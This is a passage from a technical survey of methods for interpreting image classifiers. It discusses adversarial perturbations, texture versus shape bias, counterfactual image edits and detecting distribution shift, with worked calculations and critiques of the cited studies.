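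Some of the mismatch follows from the architecture. After the last layer, the output is computed from CLS alone, so the patch vectors cannot affect it, however clearly they encode the count. In the middle layers, later computation can overwrite a copied CLS vector with information from the patches. A convolutional classifier cut at one layer has no such bypass because Ψ receives only z, so its unused factors must lie in directions of z that do not affect Ψ's output.

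The poor probe results in the middle layers are less certain than the good ones in the final layers, because the vectors could hold more than the probes found. The linear probes were trained on 750 of the dataset's 1,000 pictures, which is fewer than the 768 entries in each vector. The count may also be present in a form that no linear probe can detect.

Another limit of patching is that it replaces a whole vector, so it shows that the vector matters but not which of its properties does. The square's vector might carry the count, the position of the other object, or only the fact that another object is present. A translator with a factor for the count would let researchers change the count without changing the rest, provided that its factors passed the checks above.

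## What factors show when images are altered

Altering the picture tests the whole classifier, whereas editing a factor inside a layer tests only the part after that layer. Decoding the altered picture's representation can then show where in the network the alteration takes effect. Researchers have done this with perturbations too small to see and with pictures whose texture they replaced or removed. They have also generated realistic edits designed to change a classifier's decision.

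### A Siamese cat classified as a mountain lion

An adversarial perturbation is a change that people can hardly see but that changes a classifier's answer. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the classifier's loss L for the correct class y:

x* = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(x), y) )

The changes are tiny, but they all push the class score in the same direction. Suppose the score were a weighted sum of the 49,152 numbers in a 128 × 128 colour picture, with weights of equal size w, and each number changed by ε. Changes whose signs match the weights would shift the score by 49,152εw, while changes with random signs would typically shift it by about √49,152 εw, or 222εw. The attack would therefore be roughly 222 times as effective as random noise of the same strength.

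Rombach and colleagues applied FGSM to a ResNet-101. The network classified the original picture correctly as a Siamese cat and the attacked picture, which looks almost identical, as a mountain lion. To see what had changed inside the network, they took three steps at each of several layers:

1. Compute the original picture's invariance code, v = t(E(x) | Φ(x)).
2. Compute the attacked picture's representation, z* = Φ(x*).
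3. Combine the two and decode the result, D(t⁻¹(v | z*)).

Because v comes from the original image, any difference between a decoded picture and the original's reconstruction is due to z*. The decoded pictures gradually looked more like the mountain lion from layer to layer.

This result is almost inevitable at the end of the network, because the network computes its answer from the last layers. A representation that produces the answer "mountain lion" should decode to something like a mountain lion. The gradual build-up is more informative, but t was not trained on attacked representations. A picture decoded from a middle layer may therefore reflect how t handles unusual vectors more than what the vector contains. Decoding an image with random noise of the same strength as the attack would help separate the two, but the paper doesn't report this control.

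### Does invariance make a network vulnerable?

Rombach and colleagues also measured the share of the code's variance due to invariances at each layer. This share increased with depth, as did the effect of the attack. They describe the two as strongly correlated in the text, but claim in the figure caption that increasing invariances cause the vulnerability.

The evidence supports only the correlation, because it comes from successive layers of one network, where many things change with depth, including the number of channels and how well the layer separates the classes. A perturbation can also grow because each layer amplifies the change from the previous layer.

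A layer can be highly invariant without being vulnerable, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a picture consists of three independent numbers a, b and c, where a and c have a standard deviation of 1 and b has one of 0.01. A layer that keeps only a is highly invariant because it discards about half the total variance, but changing every input by 0.01 moves its output by only 1 percent of a standard deviation. A layer that outputs (a, 100b, c) discards nothing, but it is vulnerable because the same change moves its second entry by a full standard deviation.

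The idea that invariance causes vulnerability goes back to *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen et al., 2018), which argued that networks are too sensitive to irrelevant changes and also too invariant to relevant ones. In its distinctive examples, someone changes what a picture shows and the network's prediction stays the same, a failure that excessive invariance explains almost by definition. An FGSM attack changes the prediction while the content stays the same, so the ResNet-101 experiment is at best indirect evidence for the paper's claim. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) later found that defences against small perturbations can make networks less sensitive to changes that matter. If reducing one failure can increase the other, excessive invariance is unlikely to be the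 single cause of both.

A stronger test would compare networks that share an architecture but differ in how much they discard at a given depth, and attack all of them with the same ε.

### Elephant skin on a cat

Texture allows larger alterations that people can see and name. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether classifiers go by an object's shape or its surface. They used style transfer to redraw 160 pictures of objects with textures from 48 other pictures, which gave 1,280 cue-conflict images such as a cat with elephant skin. People and four networks sorted these into 16 categories. The shape share is

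shape share = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

where the two counts are the answers that match the shape's category and the texture's category. Other answers don't count.

| Observer | Shape share |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The architecture doesn't make this preference for texture inevitable. Geirhos and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, in which each photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer indicates the class. Its shape share was 81 percent. This network's five best guesses included the correct class for 82.6 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs. For a network trained on ordinary photographs and tested on stylised ones, the figure was only 16.4 percent.

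### Decoding both ResNet-50s

In 2020, Rombach and colleagues decoded the last hidden layer of these two networks. For ordinary photographs, samples from both networks showed the right objects. For stylised pictures, only the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet produced recognisable objects. For patches of pure texture, samples from the ordinary network consistently showed whole objects of the matching class. The stylised network could also turn sketches into photographs. They concluded that the experiment confirms the texture bias and that training on stylised pictures removes it.

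The pictures look much better than those from Rombach and colleagues' other experiments because they come from BigGAN, a pretrained generator for ImageNet classes. BigGAN takes 140 random numbers and a 128-number description of the desired class, and t learned to predict all 268 numbers from z. The generator-prior objection is especially strong here, because BigGAN will produce a convincing elephant whenever t supplies the description for elephants. A detailed sample may therefore show little more than which class the classifier predicted. t was also trained only on BigGAN's pictures, so sketches and texture patches were unlike its training data.

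Recognising a texture patch is also weak evidence of a preference for texture. A patch of elephant skin has no outline, and the people in the 2018 study recognised almost all such patches too. The failure on stylised pictures is better evidence because it shows that the ordinary network relies on something that stylisation removes. But stylisation changes colours and fine edges as well as texture.

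### How much texture the test pictures contain

Later work found that the cue-conflict images themselves favour texture. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture fills the whole picture while the shape appears only once. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly with the strength of the background as it went from white to its original texture. With the background masked, the preference also rose with the size of the object. Doubling an object's width and height quadruples its textured area but only doubles the length of its outline. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022), models preferred shape once the experimenters had adapted the pictures.

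The scoring causes problems too. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8 percent shape answers and 2 percent texture answers gets the same shape share as one with 80 and 20 percent, though it recognises far less. They also found that the shape share depends heavily on which answers are allowed. When convolutional networks could choose any class, their average accuracies were 4 percent for shape and 21 percent for texture, which corresponds to a shape share of 16 percent. Restricting the choice to the benchmark's categories raised the accuracies to 20 and 30 percent, and the corresponding share to 40 percent. People also agreed much less about the textures than about the shapes, scoring 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a new set of pictures that show one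 cue at a time, the scores were 0.80 for texture and 0.98 for shape.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Even a perfect cue-conflict test would show only which cue a network follows when two cues indicate different classes. In most photographs the cues indicate the same class, and a network may depend heavily on a cue it would not follow in a conflict. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut 800 photographs into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape. They used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter that largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people classified the same pictures.

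The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
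| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance. The same ResNet-50 architecture kept 28 percent of its accuracy with basic training and 62 percent with a modern recipe. The factors networks rely on also depend on the task. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

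The comparison between shape and texture is weaker than it looks in the table, because the alterations differ in strength. In a check of very similar settings, the smoothing filter reduced the texture measures to about 52 percent of their original level, while the 6 × 6 shuffle reduced the shape measures to about 18 percent. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts may affect the networks.

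Part of the disagreement is also about terms. Geirhos and colleagues count many bottles side by side as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would probably count some of that structure as local shape.

### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the alterations on a common scale. They describe each picture with fixed, hand-designed features and measure how well these separate the 16 categories:

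J = (scatter between categories) / (scatter within categories)

damage = 1 − J_altered / J_original

For example, if an alteration lowers J from 2.0 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. They weakened texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape by smoothly warping the picture instead of shuffling pieces of it. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from the blur than from the warping. This reverses the 2025 conclusion and again suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

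This correction has problems too. Jiang and colleagues measure J in a space they fit to the same 800 pictures, starting from up to 512 dimensions. With so few pictures for so many dimensions, some of the original separation is probably accidental, and an alteration can destroy that part without removing anything that identifies the category. Blur also damages shape. In their check, it reduced one of the two shape measures to 57 percent of its original level, while warping left both texture measures above 80 percent.

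A 2018 finding also makes blur doubtful as a test of texture reliance. Geirhos and colleagues report that their network trained on stylised pictures was more robust than the ordinary one to almost every distortion, but less robust to blur. Judged by its accuracy under blur, that network would appear to rely on texture more than the ordinary one, despite its 81 percent shape share.

Ordinary networks can classify many pictures from texture, and they often follow texture when it contradicts shape. Researchers still haven't settled which cue the networks depend on more in ordinary photographs, because the answer changes with how the cues are suppressed. The decoded pictures from 2020 can't settle it either, since none of them compares the two cues at equal strength.

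### Edits that change a decision

Researchers can also search for a change that makes the classifier assign a particular picture to a different class, rather than choosing the alteration in advance. The edited picture, called a counterfactual example, shows what would have to be different for the classifier to call a face smiling, for instance. An adversarial perturbation also changes the class but explains nothing to a person, so a useful counterfactual has to be realistic and change only what matters to the classification. Most methods use a generative model to keep the picture realistic.

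Hvilshøj, Assent and Iosifidis (2021), in *ECINN*, use an invertible network that is both the classifier and the generator. Like ProtoFlow, it turns a picture into a latent vector u = f(x) and classifies it by comparing normal distributions. Each class has a single distribution with mean μ and variance one, so with equally likely classes, the prediction is the class with the nearest mean. ECINN also computes the average latent vector m of all training pictures that the network assigns to each class. To change class p into class q, it adds a multiple of the difference between the averages and runs the network backwards:

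Δ = m_q − m_p

x̂ = f⁻¹( f(x) + αΔ )

The value α₀ that puts the vector exactly on the boundary between the two classes has a formula. With w = μ_q − μ_p,

α₀ = w · ( (μ_p + μ_q)/2 − u ) / (w · Δ)

Suppose μ_p = (0, 0), μ_q = (4, 0) and u = (1, 2), and suppose the averages m equal the means μ. Then w = Δ = (4, 0), and α₀ = (4 × 1) / 16 = 0.25. With this value, the edit moves u to (2, 2), which is equally far from both means. To produce a convincing member of the new class, ECINN uses α₁ = 4/5 + α₀/2 = 0.925, which moves u to (4.7, 2), where the probability of class q is about 99.998 percent. The second entry stays at 2 in both edits, which illustrates how an edit can preserve properties unrelated to the class.

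The choice of α₁ is a rule of thumb. It moves an image across the boundary between two classes whenever α₀ is below 1.6, so it fails only for images that lie far beyond their own class's mean, away from the other class. Hvilshøj and colleagues observed no such failures.

The first test of the method used FakeMNIST, where the label depends on which of ten pixels in the top left corner is white, not on the digit. ECINN moved the white pixel and left the digit unchanged. On ordinary MNIST, it changed the digit but kept the slant and thickness of the strokes.

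Hvilshøj and colleagues trained one network to detect lipstick in photographs of faces and another to detect heavy makeup. The differences between the original and edited pictures were almost the same for both networks and covered the whole face, not just the lips. They conclude that the lipstick network had learned to detect makeup in general.

That is plausible, but the averages could produce a similar pattern on their own. Adding αΔ changes the log-odds between the two classes by α(w · Δ), so any part of Δ perpendicular to w alters the image without affecting that decision. If people with lipstick usually wear other makeup, m_q − m_p will include that makeup whether or not the classifier relies on it, just as the beard direction also changed gender. Editing along w itself would remove this uncertainty.

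### StylEx and DiffEx

ECINN needs an invertible classifier. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduced StylEx, which trains a generator to explain an existing classifier. The generator learns to rebuild images so that the frozen classifier gives nearly the same output for the rebuilt image as for the original. StylEx then changes the generator's internal style values one at a time and keeps those that most affect the classifier's output. This gives several separate attributes for each decision instead of one combined edit. Lang and colleagues applied StylEx to animals, leaves, faces and retinal images, and used user studies to check that people could understand the attributes.

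Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues (2025), in *DiffEx*, replace the generator with a diffusion model. Their method works in three stages:

1. An encoder turns the picture into a code and appends the classifier's score. The diffusion model learns to rebuild the picture from this code, with a penalty if the classifier's output changes.
2. Small networks learn directions in the space of codes. Training rewards each direction for having a similar effect on different pictures, and different directions for having different effects.
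3. The method shifts a sample of pictures along each direction and keeps the direction with a large enough average effect on the class probability. It then sets aside the pictures that this direction explains and repeats the search.

For a classifier of male and female faces, shorter hair raised the probability of "male" and lipstick raised the probability of "female". Bourou and colleagues mainly want to find changes in cells that are hard to see. They edited pictures of untreated breast cancer cells towards the class treated with the drug Latrunculin B. One direction removed the cytoplasm and all but one nucleus, another removed most of the cytoplasm but kept several nuclei, and a third moved the nuclei closer together and dimmed the red channel. Edits towards the untreated class restored cytoplasm and added nuclei or moved them apart. For another drug, Nocodazole, edits towards the treated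 class scattered the Golgi apparatus, as the drug is known to do, and edits towards the untreated class gathered it together. Measurements of the real pictures with separate software supported this, although one sentence in the paper attributes the scattering to the untreated cells, apparently by mistake.

### Which model an edit explains

Like ProtoFlow, ECINN has no separate generator that could misrepresent the classifier, but it can explain only its own classifications. StylEx and DiffEx can explain an existing classifier, but what they show comes partly from the generator trained alongside it.

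When DiffEx edits a face and the classifier's answer changes, the change shows how the classifier responds to the edit, but the generator determines which properties change together. If a direction shortens the hair and also makes the jaw slightly wider, the classifier may be responding only to the jaw, while a person notices the hair. DiffEx makes this more likely by including the classifier's score in the code. A direction could raise the score, and the generator would then add whatever usually accompanies a high score in the training pictures. Attributing the response to lipstick, for example, would require changing only the lips and running the classifier again.

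A search also can't reveal that the classifier uses a property if the generator can't produce that property. Decoded samples from a conditional INN have the same limit.

### Measuring realism and relevance

DiffEx's evaluation uses two common measures. Kernel Inception Distance compares edited pictures with real ones as a group, and lower values are better. Structural similarity compares each edited picture with its original, and identical pictures score 1. For the face classifier, DiffEx had a Kernel Inception Distance of 0.12 and a structural similarity of 0.67, compared with 0.13 and 0.55 for an earlier diffusion method. The earlier method found no explanations for the cell pictures. Neither measure shows whether an edit changed what the classifier uses.

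In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) tested such measures on three methods. One adjusts pixels directly by gradient descent, another also uses an autoencoder to guide the search, and the third is ECINN. The table gives the results for faces. FID here uses features from a small classifier, so the values aren't comparable with those in earlier tables.

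| Method | Prediction changed | Size of change in pixels | FID | Second classifier agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on pixels | 96.1% | 147 | 205.6 | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent with autoencoder | 81.1% | 344 | 484.1 | 32.8% |
| ECINN | 99.3% | 684 | 98.4 | 89.9% |

Direct gradient descent does well on the first two measures because it makes tiny changes that resemble an adversarial attack. Its worse FID score here reflects its less realistic pictures, but on MNIST it had a better FID score than ECINN even though its edits were harder for people to recognise as the new digit. ECINN explains an invertible classifier and the other two methods explain an ordinary one, so the table is more useful for judging the measures than for choosing the best method.

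The last column shows a remedy that Hvilshøj and colleagues propose. They train a second classifier, called the oracle, and count how often it gives edited pictures the same class as the classifier being explained. Adversarial changes tend to work on only one network, so they should score badly. But the score also depends on the oracle. For the same MNIST edits made by gradient descent, agreement was 73 percent with oracles trained on pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5 and 48 percent with oracles trained on values from 0 to 1.

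The oracle can also penalise an accurate explanation. Suppose a classifier recognises ships by the water around them. A faithful edit would remove the water and leave the ship, but an oracle that relies on the hull would still classify the image as a ship. The edit would score badly even though it correctly revealed the first classifier's reliance on water. A low score can therefore mean either that the edit is meaningless or that the classifier relies on unusual features.

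Another proposed measure, the Label Variation Score, helps separate these cases. It uses a separate classifier for each of several labels and measures how much each classifier's output changes after the edit. On FakeMNIST, ECINN's edits strongly affected the classifier for the corner pixel and had no effect on the one for the digit, while both gradient methods also altered the digit. For the ship, classifiers for "water" and "hull" would show which of the two the edit had changed, if someone had labelled both.

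## What factors show when the data distribution changes

The images a classifier receives in use rarely match its training data exactly. When a hospital buys a new scanner or a shop starts selling different products, a whole collection of inputs can differ from the training data. Measuring accuracy on labelled examples shows whether the difference matters, but not what it consists of. Comparing the factors found in the new inputs with those in the training data can help name the difference.

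### New appearance and new content

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, as when noise degrades photographs of familiar objects. In semantic shift, the distribution of labels for a given input, p(y | x), changes. The paper's examples of semantic shift are mostly pictures of things outside the classifier's list of classes, such as handwritten digits shown to an ImageNet classifier.

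The formulas don't separate the two cleanly, because pictures of new objects also change p(x). A more practical criterion is whether the correct label is still one of the classifier's classes. If it isn't, every label the classifier can assign is wrong, and the most anyone can do is detect that the image belongs to none of its classes.

The same classes can also occur in new proportions, and this alone can change how often a factor appears. Suppose the old data are half chairs, 80 percent of them photographed indoors, and half trucks, all photographed outdoors. Then 40 percent of the pictures show an indoor scene. If the new data contain only chairs, the share rises to 80 percent, although the chair photographs look the same as before. Comparing the old and new data within each class shows whether appearance has changed too.

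### Comparing two datasets factor by factor

The comparison takes four steps:

1. Run both datasets through the frozen classifier and translate the hidden vectors.
2. For each factor, measure how far its distribution in the new data differs from that in the old.
3. Check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.
4. Rank the factors by the size of the difference.

For a factor with a single value, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is a common measure. It is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

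D = max over c of | F_old(c) − F_new(c) |

F(c) is the share of pictures whose value is at most c. Suppose two factors have the following values in 100 old and 100 new pictures.

| Factor | Data | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | old | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Indoors | new | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Roundness | old | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Roundness | new | 33 | 39 | 28 |

For "indoors", the share of pictures with a low value falls from 0.60 to 0.20, and the share with a low or medium value falls from 0.90 to 0.50, so the largest gap, D, is 0.40. For roundness, the gaps are 0.03 and 0.02, so D is 0.03. The usual 5 percent significance level is halved to 2.5 percent because there are two tests. At that level D has to exceed about 0.21, so only "indoors" shows a significant shift.

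Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *Failing Conceptually*, rank concepts by each one's share of the total:

score_i = D_i / Σ_k D_k

Here the scores are 0.40 / 0.43 = 0.93 and 0.07. The scores always add up to one, so some concept comes first even when nothing has changed. Values of 0.04 and 0.02, both well within chance, would give 0.67 and 0.33. The ranking is therefore meaningful only after the significance test. That test depends on the number of pictures: with 10,000 in each set, the threshold drops to about 0.021, and the negligible change in roundness becomes significant.

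An invertible translator needs a different measure, because the entries of its factors have meaning only as a group. Testing them one by one could give another result after a rotation that changes nothing of substance. The maximum mean discrepancy, which Wijaya and colleagues also use, compares whole vectors through a similarity function k:

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are factor vectors from the old data, and b and b′ are from the new data. If k depends only on the distance between two vectors, rotating the factor does not change the result.

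Testing factors separately also misses changes in how they combine. If the old data contain equal numbers of red circles and blue squares, and the new data contain equal numbers of blue circles and red squares, the proportions of each colour and shape are the same. But a classifier that learned to recognise circles by their red colour would be wrong every time. Applying the maximum mean discrepancy to all factors at once can detect this change, though it doesn't identify a single factor.

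### Simulated shifts with known answers

Wijaya and colleagues tried the procedure, which they call Concept Bottleneck Shift Detection, on two sets of computer-drawn pictures. dSprites contains white squares, ellipses and hearts in 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 × 32 positions. 3dshapes contains three-dimensional objects that vary in size, shape and orientation, and in the colours of the floor, wall and object. They then changed the test data, for example by removing pictures of one class or one size, moving or shearing the pictures, or adding noise. They used samples of 10 to 10,000 pictures and ran each setting 100 times.

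All the networks were small and convolutional. One predicted the concepts. Another had the same three convolutional layers but predicted only the task label, which for dSprites is the shape. In the ranking of concepts, shape came top when one class was removed, size when the mix of sizes changed, and the two position concepts when the images were moved.

The task classifier's outputs were a poor basis for detecting changes unrelated to its task. Tests on its predicted labels never detected the shift in size, and tests on its probabilities detected it only in some cases with large samples. That makes sense, because the network already recognises shapes with 100 percent accuracy, and its task doesn't require its outputs to reflect size. Principal component analysis and random projection, which compress pixels without a task, missed a change that was relevant to the task, the removal of a shape.

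The concept network had an advantage because it alone was trained with labels for every concept. Unlike the translators discussed so far, it reads the pixels directly, so it describes the data rather than what the shape classifier represents. A translator attached to the shape classifier's last hidden layer might be unable to recover size.

When Gaussian noise was added to dSprites images, the method detected that the data had changed but misidentified the change, a limitation its successes don't reveal. The noise shifted every concept, size and rotation most of all, although adding noise doesn't resize or turn any object.

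A trained translator is a fixed function, so two datasets with the same distribution of pictures also have the same distribution of factor values, even if the translator is inaccurate. A difference in factor values beyond chance is therefore good evidence of some shift. To identify the shift correctly, the translator must be accurate on the new pictures too.

The concept network predicted rotation correctly for only 52 percent of ordinary pictures, but this low accuracy has a harmless explanation. A square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn, so a picture of either doesn't fully determine its rotation. If the three shapes are equally common, even an ideal predictor would score only about (1/4 + 1/2 + 1) / 3, or 58 percent.

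### What FaceNet keeps of an animal's face

Showing animal faces to a network trained only on human faces is a far larger shift. Rombach and colleagues did this in 2020 with the convolutional network FaceNet. They kept FaceNet frozen, trained an autoencoder on human and animal faces together, and trained a new conditional INN, t, on animal faces for each of five layers.

The samples kept the animal's general appearance at least up to the pooling layer near the end of the network, and some of it remained even in the final embedding. Rombach and colleagues conclude that FaceNet can generalise surprisingly far, provided the pictures have some symmetry and resemble human faces.

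Only sample pictures, not measurements, support the conclusion about generalisation. The samples suggest that FaceNet's layers retain visible differences between animals. But layers with random weights also retain a good deal of visible information, so the conclusion needs a comparison with an untrained FaceNet. It would also help to measure whether two photographs of the same kind of animal lie closer together in the embedding than photographs of different kinds, because FaceNet could hold information about fur and ears in a form that has little effect on those distances.

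After retraining on animals, t had learned which animal pictures go with which FaceNet vectors, so its samples show what those vectors still distinguish. If Rombach and colleagues had kept a t and an autoencoder trained only on people, the samples would probably have shown distorted human faces. Someone could easily have mistaken these for how FaceNet represents a cat, but they would mostly have reflected what t and the decoder had learned to produce.

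### Homes and cars

Text-based translators make it easy to compare many concepts. Moayeri and colleagues mapped the features of a ResNet-50 linearly to CLIP's space and compared ImageNet with ObjectNet, a collection of photographs taken in people's homes, on which ImageNet classifiers perform poorly. ObjectNet images were significantly more similar to "indoors" than ImageNet images were, by a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. They suggest keeping a bank of concepts for a classifier in use and flagging any concept whose similarity to the incoming images shifts.

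They offer this as a proof of concept, but the test was lenient because they knew where the photographs came from and chose an obvious phrase. They also don't quantify the difference or give an example of a concept that stayed the same.

The result has at least two other possible explanations. ImageNet includes many wild animals and vehicles, so part of the difference may come from which objects appear, as with the chairs and trucks. The linear map could also add "indoors" to any picture of a household object, because it was fitted on ImageNet, where such objects usually appear in rooms. Comparing photographs of the same class in both collections would reduce both problems.

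Bu and Gandelsman tracked two concepts from year to year in Stanford Cars, a labeled set of car photographs, using the ResNet version of CLIP. For each concept, they picked the five neuron-head pairs whose directions were most similar to the concept's text vector. They divided the length of these pairs' contribution by the length of the whole output and compared the result with the true share of cars that fit the concept.

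The two yearly proportions followed similar trends, with average correlations of 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible". Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance a straight-line fit would explain, about 72 and 50 percent. Bu and Gandelsman describe a correlation between two yearly proportions, but they name the point-biserial coefficient, which relates a yes-or-no label to a number. They may therefore have computed it over individual cars within each year and then averaged the results. In that case, it would measure how well the score picks out yellow cars rather than how closely it follows the yearly trend.

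One pass per picture gives the contributions of tens of thousands of pairs, so monitoring many concepts would take little compute. How well this works for concepts other than these two is unknown. If a pair responds to several things, its contribution could also rise because of something other than the monitored concept.

### Dictionary entries on shifted pictures

An SAE can register changes that nobody thought to name. In their study of July 2026, Karmacharya and colleagues trained SAEs on several layers of two frozen ImageNet classifiers, the transformer ViT-B/16 and the convolutional ResNet-50. For each layer l and class c, they stored the average code μ_{c,l}. A new picture's score is the average similarity between its code a_l and that of the class the classifier predicts for it:

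S(x) = average over l of cos( a_l, μ_{c,l} )

A low score means the picture activates an unusual combination of entries for its predicted class.

Detection scores are areas under the ROC curve, in percent, so 50 is equivalent to random guessing. For semantic shift, the method averaged 92.4 with the transformer, compared with 89.4 for the best of seven other methods. With ResNet-50, the figures were 89.6 and 89.3, too close to show a real advantage. The transformer's scores varied widely by dataset, reaching 98.6 for handwritten digits but only 72.6 for SSB-Hard, a set of new classes that are hard to tell from ImageNet's.

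Which layer worked best depended on the shift. In the transformer, earlier layers gave the best separation for texture pictures and for ImageNet-C, which contains artificially corrupted photographs. In the last layer, the corrupted photographs largely overlapped with ordinary ones. This overlap makes corruption harder to detect, but it may be a good sign for classification accuracy, since a network that ignores noise should represent noisy and clean photographs of dogs alike.

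Karmacharya and colleagues also examined which concepts are active for shifted pictures, but only in the transformer. A vision-language model (GPT-5.5) named each SAE entry from the 25 ImageNet pictures that activated it most. The researchers then asked the same model whether the names of the most active entries fitted each of 200 ordinary pictures, 200 with semantic shift and 200 with covariate shift. The names fitted ordinary pictures more often than either kind of shifted picture, and the gap was larger in later layers.

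For semantic shift, some of that gap is probably unavoidable. Later entries tend to have more specific names, and ImageNet has no digits or chest scans. A specific name taken from its photographs is therefore unlikely to fit such images, though an early entry for bright yellow still could. The result for covariate shift is more informative because most of the objects are still familiar. If a blurred dog activates an entry for furniture, either the layer represents the dog wrongly or the entry no longer means what its name suggests.

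The vision-language model may also make more mistakes on degraded pictures, and it was instructed to reject a name only if it clearly didn't apply. Karmacharya and colleagues recommend reading the pattern across layers "diagnostically rather than causally", since a mismatch in a late layer may have started in an earlier one. Comparing the shifted pictures the classifier gets right with those it gets wrong would show whether mismatched concepts accompany errors.

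### Do robust networks hold more concepts?

Some classifiers lose much less accuracy than others when the data distribution changes, so another approach is to look for differences in their layers' representations. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) compared 39 models built on two sizes of ResNet and three vision transformers. They tested accuracy on ImageNet and on five related datasets, including ObjectNet and a set of sketches. CLIP models that classify by comparing pictures with class names kept the largest share of their accuracy. Training them further on ImageNet lowered that share. Classifiers trained only on ImageNet typically lost more than half of their accuracy.

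To count concepts, Crabbé and colleagues found the main directions that each model's final layer uses to compute class scores. They counted a concept from the Broden collection as present if at least one direction separated pictures with the concept from pictures without it, with an average precision of at least 0.9. The robust CLIP models had substantially more concepts than the classifiers trained on ImageNet. Among the ResNet-50 models, 105 concepts occurred only in the robust CLIP model.

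A network can hold many concepts without being robust. Crabbé and colleagues also counted concepts in CLIP models trained on ImageNet pictures with captions, which are not robust. Those trained with the pictures' titles, or with titles and descriptions, held about as many concepts as some of the robust models. Adding tags to the captions reduced the count almost to that of an ordinary ResNet-50. The number of concepts therefore seems to depend more on the text used in training than on anything connected with robustness.

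A statistic without any human meaning did better. Many robust models have a few entries in z that are far larger than the rest, and kurtosis measures this:

kurtosis = average over i of ( (z_i − mean) / standard deviation )⁴

Kurtosis is 3 for normally distributed entries and about 98 when 99 of 100 entries are equal and one differs. Crabbé and colleagues found values far above 3 only in robust models, though not in all of them. They suspect that large and varied training data produce both the outliers and the robustness. If so, adding outliers to a fragile network would not make it more robust.

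In both of OpenAI's smaller CLIP transformers, the most important direction best separated the textures "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated". Further training on ImageNet reduced robustness and replaced these textures with scenes such as a tennis court. A preference for texture therefore does not by itself indicate fragility. Robustness also depends on the reference data. Crabbé and colleagues cite work in which none of the models stood out for robustness when the reference data were YFCC-15M, a large set of web pictures, instead of ImageNet.

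### From a shift to lost accuracy

Detecting a shift, describing it and explaining a drop in accuracy require different evidence. The table lists what each study's evidence covers.

| Study | Network | Change in the data | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rombach and colleagues | Convolutional (FaceNet) | People to animals | Description, by sample pictures |
| Wijaya and colleagues | Convolutional | Simulated | Detection and description of the data |
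| Moayeri and colleagues | Convolutional (ResNet-50) | ImageNet to ObjectNet | Description by one concept, with a significance test |
| Bu and Gandelsman | Convolutional with attention pooling (CLIP) | Cars by year | Description by two concepts |
| Crabbé and colleagues | Both convolutional and transformers | ImageNet to five other sets | Correlation with accuracy across models |
| Karmacharya and colleagues | Both for detection, transformer only for concepts | Corrupted pictures and new content | Detection and description |

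None of them shows that a shift in a particular factor caused a classifier's errors. A factor can shift a great deal without affecting accuracy if the classifier doesn't use it, while even a small shift in a factor it relies on can greatly reduce accuracy.

With labels for some of the new pictures, simple accounting gives a first estimate. Suppose a classifier is right for 90 percent of outdoor pictures and 60 percent of indoor ones, and the share of indoor pictures rises from 20 to 80 percent. The expected accuracy changes as follows:

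before: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84

after: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66

If the measured accuracy on the new data is 66 percent, the new mix accounts for the whole drop. If it is 50 percent, something else lowers accuracy by another 16 points. Even a result of exactly 66 percent doesn't prove that the indoor setting confuses the classifier, because indoor pictures may also be darker or show smaller objects.

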